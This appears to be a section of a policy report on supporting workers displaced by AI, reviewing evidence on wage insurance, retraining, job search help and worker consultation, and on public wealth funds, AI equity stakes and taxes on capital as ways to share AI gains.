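The scheme may do less elsewhere. The main estimates cover the firms, about half of those with approved petitions, where the researchers predicted that many workers would use wage insurance. Choosing the firms in other ways gives earnings gains of $12,000 to $22,000. The comparison group was also unusual, because younger workers had to train to keep their extended unemployment benefits, and training can delay a return to work. Hyman and colleagues simulated less generous benefits and concluded that this did not explain the result. *Wage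 Insurance and Labor Market Trajectories* (Hyman, Kovak and colleagues, 2021), an earlier study using Virginia data, also found a short-term gain in employment but suggested that wage insurance and TAA training might have similar long-term effects.

Canada had tested a more generous version in the mid-1990s, with much weaker results. The Earnings Supplement Project enrolled 8,144 people in five places, including Toronto and Winnipeg, and offered wage insurance to a randomly chosen half. Random assignment makes its design stronger than that of the American study, which has to assume that nothing else differs between the groups. *Lessons Learned from the Earnings Supplement Project* (Voyer, 2010) set out the findings for a government meeting on displaced workers.

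| | TAA wage insurance | Earnings Supplement Project |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the pay gap | 50% | 75% |
| Maximum payment | US$10,000 in total | C$250 a week |
| Deadline for finding a job | None within the two-year period | 26 weeks after the offer |
| Effect on employment | Up 8 to 17 points over the first two years | Full-time work within six months up 4.4 points |
| Effect on earnings | Up US$18,260 over four years | 4.6% lower after 15 months |
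| Effect on government budgets | Net saving | Net cost of C$1,340 per person in the first 15 months |

The deadline is the most convincing explanation for the difference. Six in ten of the Canadians with an offer failed to find a job within 26 weeks, so they could not receive any payment. The rules also excluded jobs of less than 30 hours a week, and only two in ten received money. In the American study, more than 30% of the eligible workers who found jobs took longer than 26 weeks to find them. TAA's history also supports this explanation. The pilot version had a 26-week deadline and few participants, and many more people took part after Congress removed the deadline in 2009, although the reform changed other rules too.

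A German scheme for workers over 50 paid half the gap between their old and new pay in the first year and 30% in the second. The obstacle there was having to apply before starting the new job. Participation was so low that researchers could not measure the effects with any precision.

The two groups also differed in age. The American estimate applies to people of about 50, while the Canadian trial included younger adults, who may have had better prospects without help. Canada's results also cover only 15 months, which is too short to capture gains that build up over several years.

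Voyer offered another explanation, that a supplement for people who find work cannot do much where jobs are scarce. If so, it would be least effective in recessions, when Briggs expects most AI layoffs. But in the American study, most of the workers were looking for jobs in the years after the 2008 financial crisis, and the effects were no smaller in counties with high unemployment. Neither trial took place in an economy where technology was steadily reducing the number of jobs.

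### Bad jobs and wasted payments

Critics of wage insurance worry that it subsidizes bad jobs. If the government covers half of a pay cut, workers may settle for a job below their abilities and still be stuck in it when the payments end. The Canadian results lend this some support. Average earnings were lower in the group offered the supplement, and Voyer thought a few people had taken worse-paid jobs than they otherwise would have. Focus group participants said the supplement made them willing to consider entry-level jobs, but didn't make them search harder or start sooner.

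Hyman and colleagues found no sign of this in the United States. In their first full quarter back at work, eligible workers earned about as much as ineligible workers, and their employers were similar in age and size. The researchers could rule out a fall of more than about 3% in job quality, measured by typical pay at those employers. They think two effects canceled out. Workers may have accepted lower offers, but they also returned to work earlier, and offers tend to get worse the longer someone is unemployed.

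Still, wage insurance did not lead to better jobs. Its early supporters hoped it would help people move from declining industries to growing ones and learn new skills on the job, but eligible workers were no more likely than others to change industry. A displaced bookkeeper may therefore use the payments to take another bookkeeping job, which AI could also replace. TAA's training component aimed more directly at this problem.

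Another objection is that much of the money goes to people who would have taken the same job anyway. In Canada the offer raised full-time employment by 4.4 percentage points, while about 20% of the group received payments. As a rough guide, perhaps one recipient in five found work because of the supplement. Voyer thought this waste was hard to avoid. A government that makes the offer on the first day of unemployment pays many people who would soon have found work without it. If it waits six months to see who needs help, the people who do may have become harder to employ by then.

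Another Canadian trial, the Self-Sufficiency Project, shows how much the choice of participants matters. It offered earnings supplements to long-term welfare recipients who took full-time work, most of whom would probably not have found such jobs quickly. Arnold Ventures' *Evidence Summary for the Canadian Self-Sufficiency Project* (2022) reports that the project produced sizable increases in employment and earnings. The project also gave people a year to find a job.

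Paying some people who would have found work anyway is acceptable if the other recipients generate large enough savings. Hyman and colleagues estimated that the American scheme cost about $3,100 per eligible worker, including such payments, and that governments collected or saved about $10,800 over four years. Slightly over half came from lower unemployment benefits and the rest from taxes on higher earnings. On these figures, the scheme more than paid for itself. In Canada, spending on unemployment benefits barely changed, so savings there offset little of the cost.

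If the OpenAI Foundation paid for wage insurance, it would bear the full cost, while the federal and state governments would collect more taxes and spend less on unemployment benefits. The Foundation could try to recover part of the money through an agreement with a state, or treat the payments as the cost of producing evidence that might persuade a government to take over the program.

The most useful evidence would show how employers respond to wage insurance. Fewer than 0.3% of people who filed new unemployment claims were eligible for the American scheme, so companies had no reason to adjust their pay. In a national program, they might offer lower wages because the government would make up half the drop in pay for many applicants. Insured workers might also take jobs that other unemployed people would have filled. A pilot of a few hundred people could not detect either effect. The Foundation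 would have to cover most displaced workers in some towns and none in others, then compare what employers pay and how quickly people without wage insurance find work.

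## Retraining, job search help and a say for workers

Wage insurance in the United States got people back to work sooner but did not make them more likely to change industry. Retraining is the usual remedy for workers whose line of work is disappearing. The evidence on traditional programs is mixed, as Siddarth and Zaremba said, but the results vary by type of program. Ordinary government training has done little for earnings within three years, while several programs that train people for a particular industry have raised earnings by 12% or more for much longer.

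### Government training vouchers

The most rigorous national trial of federal job training began enrolling people in 2011. It covered two programs under the Workforce Investment Act (WIA), one for adults in general and one for displaced workers. Congress replaced WIA in 2014 with the similar Workforce Innovation and Opportunity Act (WIOA). Local job centers offered some people vouchers for a course with an approved provider.

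Researchers chose 28 local areas at random, enrolled more than 35,000 job seekers and assigned them to three groups by lottery. The restrictions on each group lasted 15 months. The training rates come from Mathematica's *Providing Public Workforce Services to Job Seekers* and include courses that people paid for in other ways.

| Group | What the program offered | Took any training within 30 months |
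|---|---|---|
| Basic services | Job listings and other help that needs little staff time | 34% |
| Staff help | Basic services, plus one-on-one advice and skills assessments | 41% |
| Staff help and vouchers | All of the above, plus money for training | 50% |

Adding vouchers to staff help made no significant difference to employment or earnings over the 30 months. People earned less while studying, and the group with vouchers had not made up the loss by the end of the study.

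The trial was a weak test of training itself, because so many people without vouchers trained anyway. The voucher group had only nine more trainees per 100 people. If a course raised a person's pay by $3,000 a year, the group's average pay would be $270 higher, and researchers could easily miss a difference that small. Mathematica therefore calls the result inconclusive.

Other findings suggest many of the courses were a poor fit. Only 41% of people in the voucher group who trained for a specific occupation found a job in it, and about one in five trainees left a course before finishing.

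TAA's training for workers who had lost jobs to imports looks better over a longer period. In *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?*, Hyman (2018) compared workers whose petitions had gone by chance to strict or lenient investigators. He estimated that approval raised a worker's total earnings by about $50,000 over ten years, though the yearly gain had faded to nothing by the end of that period. The estimate includes the effect of the longer unemployment benefits that came with approval, but Hyman attributes the lasting part of the gain to training.

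Earlier evaluations were much less favorable. The Heritage Foundation's *Trade Adjustment Assistance* cites a 2012 government-commissioned evaluation and three older ones as evidence that TAA did not improve participants' job prospects. The Heritage Foundation is a conservative think tank and wanted Congress to let the program expire, but researchers do disagree about TAA's effects. Timing may explain part of the disagreement, because TAA paid some workers for up to two years of full-time training. A study that stops after three or four years includes all the pay they gave up during training but only the start of any gain.

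### Training for a particular industry

Sector programs prepare people for jobs in one industry, such as health care or information technology, where local employers are hiring. Community organizations usually run them. *Why Do Sectoral Employment Programs Work?* (Katz, Roth and colleagues, 2021) reviewed four randomized evaluations covering eight programs and 6,465 people. In the evaluations of shorter courses, participants earned 14% to 39% more than the comparison group in the second year. Three of the evaluations followed people for at least five years, and the latest earnings gains in those were 12% to 34%.

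| Program | Training | Effect on yearly earnings | Cost per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per Scholas, New York | 15 weeks in IT | Up 26% in year 2 | $4,459 |
| St. Nick's Alliance, New York | 5 to 12 weeks in environmental cleanup | Little effect in year 2 | $7,527 |
| Project Quest, San Antonio | 1 to 3 years of community college, for health care | Up 21% in year 6 and 15% in year 11 | About $10,500 |
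| Year Up, nationwide | 6 months of classes and a 6-month internship, mostly in IT and business | Up 39% in year 2 and 34% in year 5 | $23,135 |

The Project Quest figure leaves out what the colleges spent. The other three figures subtract the cost of similar services for the comparison group. Year Up, which takes only people aged 18 to 24, was the most expensive but produced benefits worth 1.66 times its cost within five years.

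Year Up participants gained mainly by getting better-paid jobs. Eighteen months after joining, 46% were working for at least $15 an hour, compared with 15% of the comparison group. The program's effect on employment faded in the third year, but its effect on pay did not.

The programs screen applicants. Per Scholas, for instance, required a high school diploma or its equivalent, and other providers asked for math and reading at a sixth- to tenth-grade level. Interviews and compulsory sessions also discouraged people who were not committed. Researchers held the lottery only among applicants who had passed, so screening cannot explain why participants did better than the comparison group. But the results don't show how well a program open to everyone would work, and it might do worse.

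Close ties with employers help staff choose what to teach. Per Scholas taught computer repair in the early 2000s and a wider range of IT skills by the 2010s, and it raised earnings substantially in both periods. Most of the programs also lead to a credential that many employers recognize. In the later Per Scholas trial, 54% of participants earned a credential relevant to the industry, against 8% of the comparison group.

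Employers have a reason not to pay for training that leads to portable credentials, since a competitor can hire the worker away once the course is over. A foundation does not have this problem, so such training is a sensible use of its money.

The programs also teach workplace skills, help people finish their courses, and stay in touch with them and their employers after they start work. Each part's contribution is hard to isolate, but WorkAdvance, the evaluation that included St. Nick's Alliance and the later Per Scholas trial, provides some evidence. Two other providers in it initially tried to place people in jobs straight away, but later trained them first. Katz and colleagues compared the two periods and concluded that the training was probably crucial, and that screening and placement alone would not have produced the same gains.

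These results may not carry over to people who lose work to AI. Most participants were low-income adults without a college degree, and the programs got them into industries that might otherwise have overlooked them. An accountant with 20 years' experience already has credentials and contacts, and may struggle to find any course that leads back to the same salary. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also found that employment fell among young workers in exposed occupations, so IT is a riskier choice than it was during these trials, and health care may be safer.

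### Retraining workers exposed to AI

The main evidence on AI-exposed workers comes from government records. *How Retrainable are AI-Exposed Workers?* (Hyman, Lahey and colleagues, 2025) matched people who trained under WIA or WIOA between 2012 and 2024 with similar people who received only job search help. An occupation is exposed if AI could do many of its tasks, whether or not employers already use it for them. The most common exposed occupations among trainees were customer service representative, cashier and office clerk, one of the researchers told the Harvard Gazette (2025).

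Before 2020, trainees from occupations exposed to AI earned about $1,000 more per quarter than the similar workers they were matched with. From 2022 to 2024, the difference was $3,000. The researchers attribute the gains mainly to people moving into less exposed occupations and, to a smaller extent, to courses that teach skills AI complements.

In the August 2025 version of the study, which used records through 2023, trainees from exposed jobs who aimed for another exposed occupation gained about $1,040 a quarter, 29% less than the average for all trainees from exposed jobs. Retraining for jobs that use a lot of AI may therefore not always be the best choice. Still, the researchers estimated that in 25% to 40% of occupations, workers could move to more exposed work and earn more.

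The estimates could be too high. Caseworkers help decide who gets training and may pick the most motivated people. The main sample in the August version also includes only people who had earnings in all three quarters after the program, although the result barely changed when the researchers relaxed that rule. The largest gains came when employers were short of staff, and they might shrink in a recession.

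Jacobs and Canedy (2026), in *Did US Worker Retraining Reduce Participant Automation Exposure?*, examined the same system more broadly and were less optimistic. In 23 million records, mostly from 2017 to 2023, only about 5% of participants received any training. Among participants whose records were complete enough to tell, 45% returned to their old industry and 27% to their old occupation.

More than three-quarters of the trainees earned more afterward, but only 39% moved to jobs with less routine mental work. Some of the rise in pay would probably have happened anyway, because people often sign up for training after a temporary drop in earnings. Trainees also started from a low base, earning about half as much as other participants.

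The two studies conflict less than they appear to. Jacobs and Canedy measured how routine a job is, which is a better guide to what older software could automate than to what AI can do. A person who leaves routine work can become more exposed to AI. Most of their records cover people who never trained, while Hyman, Lahey and colleagues concentrated on those who did. Together, the studies suggest that training can move a cashier into safer work, but that the public system helps very few people make such a move.

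Jobs that are safer from AI now may still be automated later. The most common job after training was driving a heavy truck, which accounted for 16% of trainees. Although chatbots cannot do that job, self-driving trucks might replace the drivers.

Apprenticeships, in which people earn a wage while they learn, had the highest success rate in Jacobs and Canedy's data, although people who get apprenticeships may have had better prospects to begin with. Apprenticeships made up only 2% of WIOA training in 2023–24, and a funder could help employers create more of them.

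Clerical workers are a natural group for a pilot. *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?* (Manning and Aguirre, 2026) finds that most workers who are both highly exposed to AI and poorly placed to adjust if they lose their jobs are in clerical and administrative roles. The book version of the study puts this group at 3.3 million workers and the working paper puts it at 6.1 million, so the estimate depends heavily on method.

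### Job search help and the people it pushes aside

Job search help is much cheaper than retraining, and the WIA trial produced stronger evidence for it. In surveys, people with access to staff help earned $7,100, or 20%, more over 30 months than people with basic services only. Administrative records, which miss self-employment but don't rely on memory, showed a gain of $3,300, or 7%, over 36 months. Even using the lower figure, Mathematica estimated a net benefit to society of about $3,000 per person.

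That is a large gain for a group that received, on average, only 27 more minutes of one-on-one assistance than people with basic services, along with more workshops and assessments. Advisers may have helped by steering people toward better courses, since the group was also more likely to earn a credential.

A program in Nevada also had lasting effects, raising employment by more than 4% over six years. In the second half of 2009, the state required a randomly chosen group of people on unemployment benefits to attend meetings. As NBER's *Long-Term Effects of Nevada's Job-Search Assistance Program* describes, interviewers first checked whether each person was looking for work as state law required, and ended benefits for those who were not. They helped the others write a résumé and a search plan, and referred them to local employers. The program costs about $290 per participant in 2023 dollars,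 according to Social Programs That Work's *Nevada’s Reemployment and Eligibility Assessment Program*.

Although the program helped people on average, Manoli, Michaelides and Patel estimate in *Long-Term and Heterogeneous Effects of Job-Search Assistance* that it reduced long-term employment for roughly 40% of the people in the trial, some of whom went on to disability benefits. Nevada also combined help with a threat to stop payments, so its results do not show how well help works without the threat.

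People who get help may take jobs from others, as with wage insurance. Suppose an adviser sends one clerk to a vacancy that another clerk would have filled. A trial that compares the two clerks would show a success, even though the number of people with jobs has not changed.

In *Does Job Search Assistance Reduce Unemployment?*, Cheung, Egebark and colleagues (2019) describe a Swedish trial designed to measure this. It covered 72 public employment offices, most of which served a whole local labor market. The researchers randomly chose 36 offices to offer extra meetings with a caseworker, then randomly chose which newly unemployed people at those offices would get them. To see whether the program had hurt the people left out, they compared them with job seekers at the other 36 offices.

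The rate at which people left unemployment rose by 4.6% for those who got the extra meetings and fell by 3.8% for the others at the same offices. Caseworkers had not neglected the second group, so its members probably missed out on jobs that went to people who had the meetings. The effect was much larger where vacancies were scarce. The researchers' model still predicted that offering the meetings to everyone would cut the unemployment rate by about 0.2 percentage points and slightly reduce government spending.

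A French program for young, educated job seekers had worse results. In *Do Labor Market Policies Have Displacement Effects?*, Crépon, Duflo and colleagues (2012) varied the share of job seekers offered placement help across 235 local labor markets. After eight months, people who got help were more likely to have a stable job. That advantage came partly at the expense of people who didn't get help, especially in weak labor markets and where educated workers were competing with each other. It also faded over time, so the program had very little net benefit.

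Both trials are a reason for caution about relying on job search help after AI layoffs. If AI reduces the number of office jobs in a town, better job search help for some former office workers may only change who gets the remaining openings. Training for a growing industry should do less harm to other job seekers. Katz and colleagues argue this about sector programs, although the trials they reviewed did not measure it.

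The Swedish trial can also guide the design of the AI career tools that the Foundation wants to support. The extra meetings worked because caseworkers pointed people to specific, suitable vacancies early in their search. One-on-one meetings had this effect both in person and remotely, but group meetings did not lead to more referrals or jobs. A tool that finds good openings for an insurance clerk would therefore be more promising than one that gives general career advice. As with wage insurance, a trial of such a tool would need to compare whole towns.

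### What a say over AI could mean

Job search help begins after an employer has decided to cut jobs. Siddarth and Zaremba also want workers to have agency over how employers deploy AI, which could affect that decision. The weakest version is consultation, in which a company explains its plans and listens to objections but can ignore them. Works councils, elected bodies of employees, have stronger legal rights in some countries. In Germany, for example, a council can call in an outside expert at the employer's expense when it has to assess an AI system. A clause in a union contract can go further because the union can enforce it.

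Hollywood screenwriters won such clauses in 2023 after a strike of almost five months. Under the contract between the Writers Guild of America and the studios, a studio could not force writers to use AI and had to tell them when material it gave them came from AI. It also could not reduce a writer's credit or pay by treating AI-generated text as a writer's work. Writers could use AI if the studio agreed.

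The clauses protected people working on a project but did nothing for writers no studio hired. Screenwriters also had a union strong enough to stop production, while only about one in ten American workers belongs to a union. For other workers, the Foundation could pay independent experts to advise them before their employer introduces an AI system. It could then compare jobs and pay at those workplaces with those at similar ones.

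Workers can also have a say over training. In Milwaukee, employers and unions jointly set up the Wisconsin Regional Training Partnership, one of the eight programs in Katz and colleagues' review. Worker representatives played a central role in designing and running its courses, which lasted two to eight weeks and responded to requests from particular employers. In the second year, participants earned at least 27% more than the comparison group. Two other programs in the same evaluation had similar gains without giving workers this role, so it may not have caused the gains, but it was clearly compatible with them.

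### Why delivery matters

Public agencies run most training and benefit programs in the United States, and they often lack the money or staff to run them well. During the WIA trial, federal funding for the two programs fell to its lowest level in more than a decade. Some job centers closed and others cut their hours. Many local areas ran out of training money at some point, and only 31% of the people eligible for vouchers under the lottery received WIA-funded training in the first 15 months. The disappointing results for vouchers partly reflect this shortage of money.

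The quality of local management probably matters as well. Jacobs and Canedy found that the local board and state in charge of a program predicted success better than local unemployment or income did. This does not prove that some boards are better run, because boards also differ in the employers near them. But results from WorkAdvance also suggest that management matters. Its providers all followed one model, yet Per Scholas, which had years of experience with sector training, raised earnings by 26%, while St. Nick's Alliance had little effect. A successful pilot may therefore lose much of its effect when less experienced organizations copy it.

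Benefits programs need to be both fast and accurate. Equitable Growth's *Lessons from past trade adjustment policies to support displaced workers* (2026) makes speed one of its three principles for helping people adjust to job loss. Michigan's experience shows the danger of pursuing efficiency with too little human review. From 2013 to 2015, the state's unemployment agency used software called MiDAS to detect fraud and often let it decide cases alone. The agency wrongly accused about 40,000 people of fraud, demanded repayment with heavy penalties, and took money from some people's wages and tax refunds.

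Michigan later stopped leaving fraud decisions to the software, reversed most of its automated decisions and agreed in 2022 to pay $20 million to settle a lawsuit. The Foundation has promised to fund AI that speeds up public services, and claims processing is an obvious place to try this. A pilot should measure how many eligible people the agency wrongly turns down or accuses and how long it takes to correct those mistakes, as well as how quickly it pays everyone else.

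## Public wealth funds and taxes as sources of shared income

A government can share economic gains with people who never lost a job, either by owning shares in companies or by taxing the companies and their owners. The funds in Norway and Alaska that Siddarth and Zaremba cited are examples of public ownership. In 2026, the company OpenAI, Senator Bernie Sanders and the White House all discussed giving the public a stake in AI companies. Those plans are not Foundation programs, and the Foundation has not announced funding for any of them.

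### How the funds in Norway and Alaska work

Norway set up its fund by law in 1990 and made the first deposit in 1996. The state puts into the fund its income from a 78% tax on oil companies' profits, from its shares in many of the oil and gas fields, and from its two-thirds stake in Equinor, the largest producer. The central bank invests all of the money outside Norway, mostly in the shares of thousands of companies, under rules set by the finance ministry and parliament.

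Norway spends money from its wealth fund on public services instead of sending residents checks. Parliament transfers the money to the state budget, and its guideline is to spend an average of about 3% of the fund's value a year, roughly what the investments should earn after inflation. At that pace the fund should last indefinitely. It was worth about $2 trillion at the end of 2025, or some $360,000 per resident, so a 3% annual withdrawal would pay for nearly $11,000 of public services per person.

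Alaska's voters created the Permanent Fund in 1976 by amending the state constitution, which requires the state to deposit at least 25% of its mineral royalties in the fund. A state corporation invests the money, and the governor appoints its trustees. Legislators can spend the earnings but not the principal. Since 1982 the state has paid a yearly dividend to almost everyone who has lived there for a full calendar year, including children.

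Alaska's dividend has been less secure than its fund. For decades the state calculated the dividend with a formula based on five years of earnings. In 2016, after oil prices had fallen, Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half of the dividend money, and the state supreme court later ruled that dividends need the legislature's approval like other spending. Under a 2018 law, the state can withdraw 5% of the fund's average value over five years, and legislators divide that between dividends and public services. Residents received $3,284 each in 2022 and $1,000 in 2025. To give people the "durable claims" that Siddarth and Zaremba want, a new fund would need more legal protection for its dividend than Alaska's has.

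A government can also reserve the money for one service. Texas and New Mexico have had funds for decades and have used them mainly for education, according to Fortune (2026).

Leddy's *Sanders calls for tax on ‘systemically important AI activity,’ payable in equity* cites Tad DeHaven, a policy analyst at the libertarian Cato Institute, who points out that Norway and Alaska saved income from resources their governments already owned or controlled. No government owns ChatGPT, so a government that wanted a stake would have to buy shares, take them through a tax or accept them as a gift.

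Sanders argues that the public has a claim to some of the gains from AI, because AI companies built their models on humanity's collective knowledge and the creative work of tens of millions of people. This is a reasonable case for some public share, but it doesn't show how large the share should be, since investors also paid for the researchers, chips and electricity.

### Alaska's dividend and employment

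People who receive money whether or not they work may choose to work less. Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu looked for this effect in *The Labor Market Impacts of Universal and Permanent Cash Transfers* (2022). Nearly all Alaskans get the dividend, so there was no comparison group within the state. The researchers instead compared Alaska in the decades after 1982 with a "synthetic Alaska", a weighted average of other states that had closely matched Alaska's employment before that year.

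Jones and Marinescu found that the dividends had no effect on the share of people with jobs. Part-time work rose by 1.8 percentage points, or about 17%, so some people may have worked fewer hours. They think the dividends may have led some residents to work less, but that this was offset because residents spent the money in local shops and restaurants, which then needed more staff. They found suggestive evidence for this, as employment seemed to fall in industries that sell outside the state but not in those that serve local customers.

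The result is reassuring about payments of one or two thousand dollars a year, but it is weaker evidence about payments large enough to live on, which trials of regular cash payments test more directly. A national program might also boost local spending less, because a dividend funded by taxing American companies would take some of the money out of the same economy, whereas Alaska's dividend comes from oil sales and investments around the world.

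### From OpenAI's April paper to the June talks

OpenAI proposed a "Public Wealth Fund" on 6 April 2026, seven weeks before the Foundation's commitment. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Suggests Electric Grid, Safety Net Spending in AI Era* (2026) described it as one of many ideas in a policy paper on adapting to AI that outperforms people at all kinds of tasks. According to The Decoder, the fund would invest in AI companies and the wider economy, and could pay its returns directly to citizens, including those who own no shares. In the paper, OpenAI warned that the gains from AI might become concentrated in a few firms "like OpenAI" and discussed taxes on capital gains and on companies that replace workers with automated systems.

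OpenAI called the ideas in *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) "intentionally early and exploratory" on its page about the paper. It had received more than 400 responses when it stopped accepting them on 9 June.

Noema's *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age* welcomed the fund, arguing that as machines produce more of the value, most wealth will go to whoever owns them. In *OpenAI’s New ‘Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age’ is a Policymercial*, Salvaggio (2026) was more critical and thought the company was presenting itself as a responsible steward while it faced competition and prepared to sell shares to the public.

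Altman suggested a government stake to the Trump administration in early 2025, according to Tom's Hardware. The idea drew wide attention in June 2026. On 1 June, Sanders told the Senate he wanted a one-time 50% tax on the largest AI companies, payable in stock. On 5 June, Trump told reporters that a public stake would be "a beautiful thing", according to *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Supporters in the industry had stakes of only 1% to 5% in mind, according to Axios' *Trump* (2026).

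Altman also met Sanders to discuss public ownership. On 10 June Trump said he would soon meet AI executives about "giving back" to the public (Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic pledges $200 million to research AI's economic impact*). But four people told the Washington Examiner that some leading AI companies had not expected his remarks about a partnership (*Trump blindsided some AI companies with government equity talk*, 2026).

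Trump's officials disagreed about where any shares should go. Mueller (2026), in *Trump officials discussed structuring government equity stakes in AI companies*, reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted to put them into Trump Accounts, a federal savings program for children. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick preferred a type of sovereign wealth fund, which is another name for a public wealth fund. Trump Accounts would give the shares to individual children, while a fund could also pay adults and keep its shares for future generations.

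### Sanders's 50% tax

Sanders introduced the American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act on 18 June. It would apply to businesses with more than $200 million in gross receipts from AI, which includes data centers, computing infrastructure and advanced robotics as well as AI models. Each would make a one-time transfer of 50% of its equity. A company that makes no profit can still pay in stock, and the public shares in any later growth.

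Under the bill, companies such as Google that do much more than AI would have 90 days to separate their AI business from the rest. The two parts could not share directors or own stock in each other, and the public would then receive half of the AI part. Splitting them would be a huge undertaking, since the same data centers and engineers may serve both.

A seven-member commission would manage the fund. The president would nominate its members from a bipartisan list provided by Congress, and the Senate would confirm them. *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, says the commission would use its voting shares to block decisions that hurt the American people. Sanders wants the public to be able to slow AI down as well as profit from it, whereas Norway's fund was designed mainly to earn a return.

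The commission's power is one of the main objections to the bill. The Washington Examiner's *Sanders AI plan would create seven-member commission with vast influence over economy* notes that the commission's influence would extend well beyond the AI industry. Supporters can reply that a few unelected executives hold similar power now. That justifies some public oversight, but Congress could provide it through ordinary regulation, without the public owning half of each company.

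The bill would probably affect the OpenAI Foundation too. If every OpenAI shareholder gave up half their stock, the Foundation would lose half the wealth it uses to make grants. It therefore has a financial interest in which of these designs succeeds, even if it pays for independent research on them.

### The July offer and Trump Accounts

At the start of July the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had offered the US government up to 5% of the company. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Proposes Handing Over Up To 5% Stake To US Government*, OpenAI would donate the shares, and the two sides were discussing a stake of 1% to 5% but had not agreed on final terms. OpenAI hoped other AI companies would give similar stakes, but Anthropic was reportedly not in talks about a donation.

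*OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (Axios, 2026) quotes a person familiar with the talks who called them "very preliminary". A deal would probably need an act of Congress, because no law similar to the CHIPS Act, which subsidizes chip production, covers AI companies. When the government took 9.9% of the chipmaker Intel in August 2025, it could use money that Congress had already approved under that act.

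By early December OpenAI had apparently not transferred any shares, and the government had not announced an agreement. Sanders's bill had not become law either. Unless both chambers pass it before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will lapse and Sanders would have to reintroduce it.

The government puts $1,000 into a Trump Account for each child born from 2025 to 2028, and families and donors can add more. The accounts grew quickly. The White House's *Trump Accounts Top $9 Billion as Millions of American Children* (2026) reports a total of more than $9 billion as of 1 December.

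Some of the new money comes from company founders and executives. Treasury rules let donors give shares in their own companies to millions of children if they go through a charity (Lake, 2026, *Gwynne Shotwell's $300 million SpaceX pledge to Trump Accounts*). Shotwell, the president of SpaceX, pledged 2 million shares. In November SpaceX and Elon Musk promised two shares to every active account (Revell, 2026, *Trump Accounts explained*). At the $150 a share implied by Shotwell's pledge, two shares would be a one-time gift of about $300 per child. Bessent also said that one of Anthropic's co-founders planned a large donation, but he did not name the co-founder or give an amount (EconoTimes, 2026, *Bessent Says Anthropic Founder Plans Large Trump Accounts Donation*).

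These gifts provide children with AI company shares without a new law, which is close to what Bessent wanted. But donors choose whether to give, and the accounts don't help adults who lose their jobs. The OpenAI Foundation is a charity that owns OpenAI stock, so it could conceivably make similar gifts, but it has not announced any plan to do so.

### What each person would receive

A stake in a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars sounds like a lot of money, but it has to be divided among a whole country. The yearly payment is:

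yearly payment = share given × company value × payout rate ÷ population

The payout rate is the percentage of the stake's value that the fund pays out each year. If OpenAI gave the fund a 5% stake when the company was worth $540 billion, a little more than at its 2025 restructuring, the stake would be worth $27 billion. A 4% payout would yield $1.08 billion a year, or about $3 for each of 340 million Americans.

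OpenAI is now worth more than that. Reuters' *OpenAI gets $11 billion funding at $1.25 trillion valuation, source says* (2026) reports that it raised $11 billion in early November at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, and 24/7 Wall St.'s *OpenAI Raises $15 Billion at a $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (2026) reports that the total reached $15 billion within a week at the same valuation. The table repeats the calculation for the $1.25 trillion valuation and for Sanders's plan. Sanders estimates that the fund would hold $7 trillion, which implies that the companies he would tax are together worth about $14 trillion.

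| Plan | Share given | Total value | Payout rate | Yearly payment per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI alone, earlier value | 5% | $540 billion | 4% | $3 |
| OpenAI alone, November 2026 | 5% | $1.25 trillion | 4% | $7 |
| OpenAI alone, half its stock | 50% | $1.25 trillion | 4% | $74 |
| All companies in Sanders's plan, smaller share | 5% | $14 trillion | 4% | $82 |
| Sanders's plan at a 4% payout | 50% | $14 trillion | 4% | $824 |
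| Sanders's plan as proposed | 50% | $14 trillion | 5% | $1,029 |

The number of companies matters about as much as the size of the share. A 50% stake in OpenAI would pay slightly less than a 5% stake in every company that Sanders would tax. OpenAI would have to be worth $170 trillion, more than the world economy produces in a year, for a 5% stake in it to pay everyone $1,000 a year.

If the government sold the entire 5% stake OpenAI has offered and split the money, each person would get a one-time payment of about $184. The offer would therefore provide little income, though it could matter as a precedent or for its effect on regulation. Investors who spoke to Axios thought the offer looked like a PR stunt, and these figures support their view unless many other companies join in.

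Sanders's $1,000 is about what Alaskans received in 2025. It depends on the fund paying out 5% a year, but growing companies often pay small dividends or none, in which case the fund would have to sell shares. If it sold 5% of its shares each year, it would have about 60% of them left after ten years. Rising share prices could make up the difference, but selling $350 billion of shares a year might push prices down.

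### Taxes on capital, rents and windfalls

A tax can raise money for the public without giving the government ownership of any company. Axios quoted Kevin Bankston, an AI governance adviser, as responding to the share offer with "JUST. TAX. THEM."

Shifting taxes from labor to capital would protect government revenue if the labor share fell. The country in the earlier example has an income of $100, of which workers get $60. If the government taxes wages at 30% and income from capital at 15%, it collects $18 from workers and $6 from owners, or 24% of national income. When income grows to $120 and wages stay at $60, it collects $27, or 22.5%. It could return to 24% by raising the tax on capital income to 18%.

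Capital gains taxes are one way to do this. In the essay that Huamani describes, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggested raising them, or taxing "relevant companies", to pay for a universal basic income. But people generally owe this tax only when they sell an asset. An American founder whose shares rise from $1 billion to $10 billion can hold them for life, and under current law the heirs can then sell without paying income tax on that gain. A higher rate might raise little money unless Congress changed this rule too.

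In theory, a government can tax economic rents heavily without discouraging useful projects, because investors would have accepted a lower return. One method is a cash-flow tax, which lets a company deduct the whole cost of an investment immediately. Suppose a company spends $100 on a project that returns $130 a year later. With a 50% cash-flow tax, the deduction cuts the company's cost to $50, and the company keeps $65 of the $130. It earns 30% with or without the tax, because the government has in effect paid half the cost and received half the revenue.

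Norway's special tax on oil profits works in much this way, which helps explain why companies still drill there even though their profits are taxed at 78%. The method would be harder to apply to AI because an AI company, unlike an oil field, can shift its profits abroad by assigning them to a subsidiary in a low-tax country that owns the software.

A windfall mechanism might take 50% of any profit above $50 billion a year, so a company earning $80 billion would pay $15 billion. Governments often impose such taxes after the profits appear. Britain introduced a 25% levy on oil and gas profits in 2022, when energy prices soared, and has since raised it twice. Investors dislike such surprises. A rule adopted before anyone knows which companies will succeed should do less damage, because investors can plan for it from the start.

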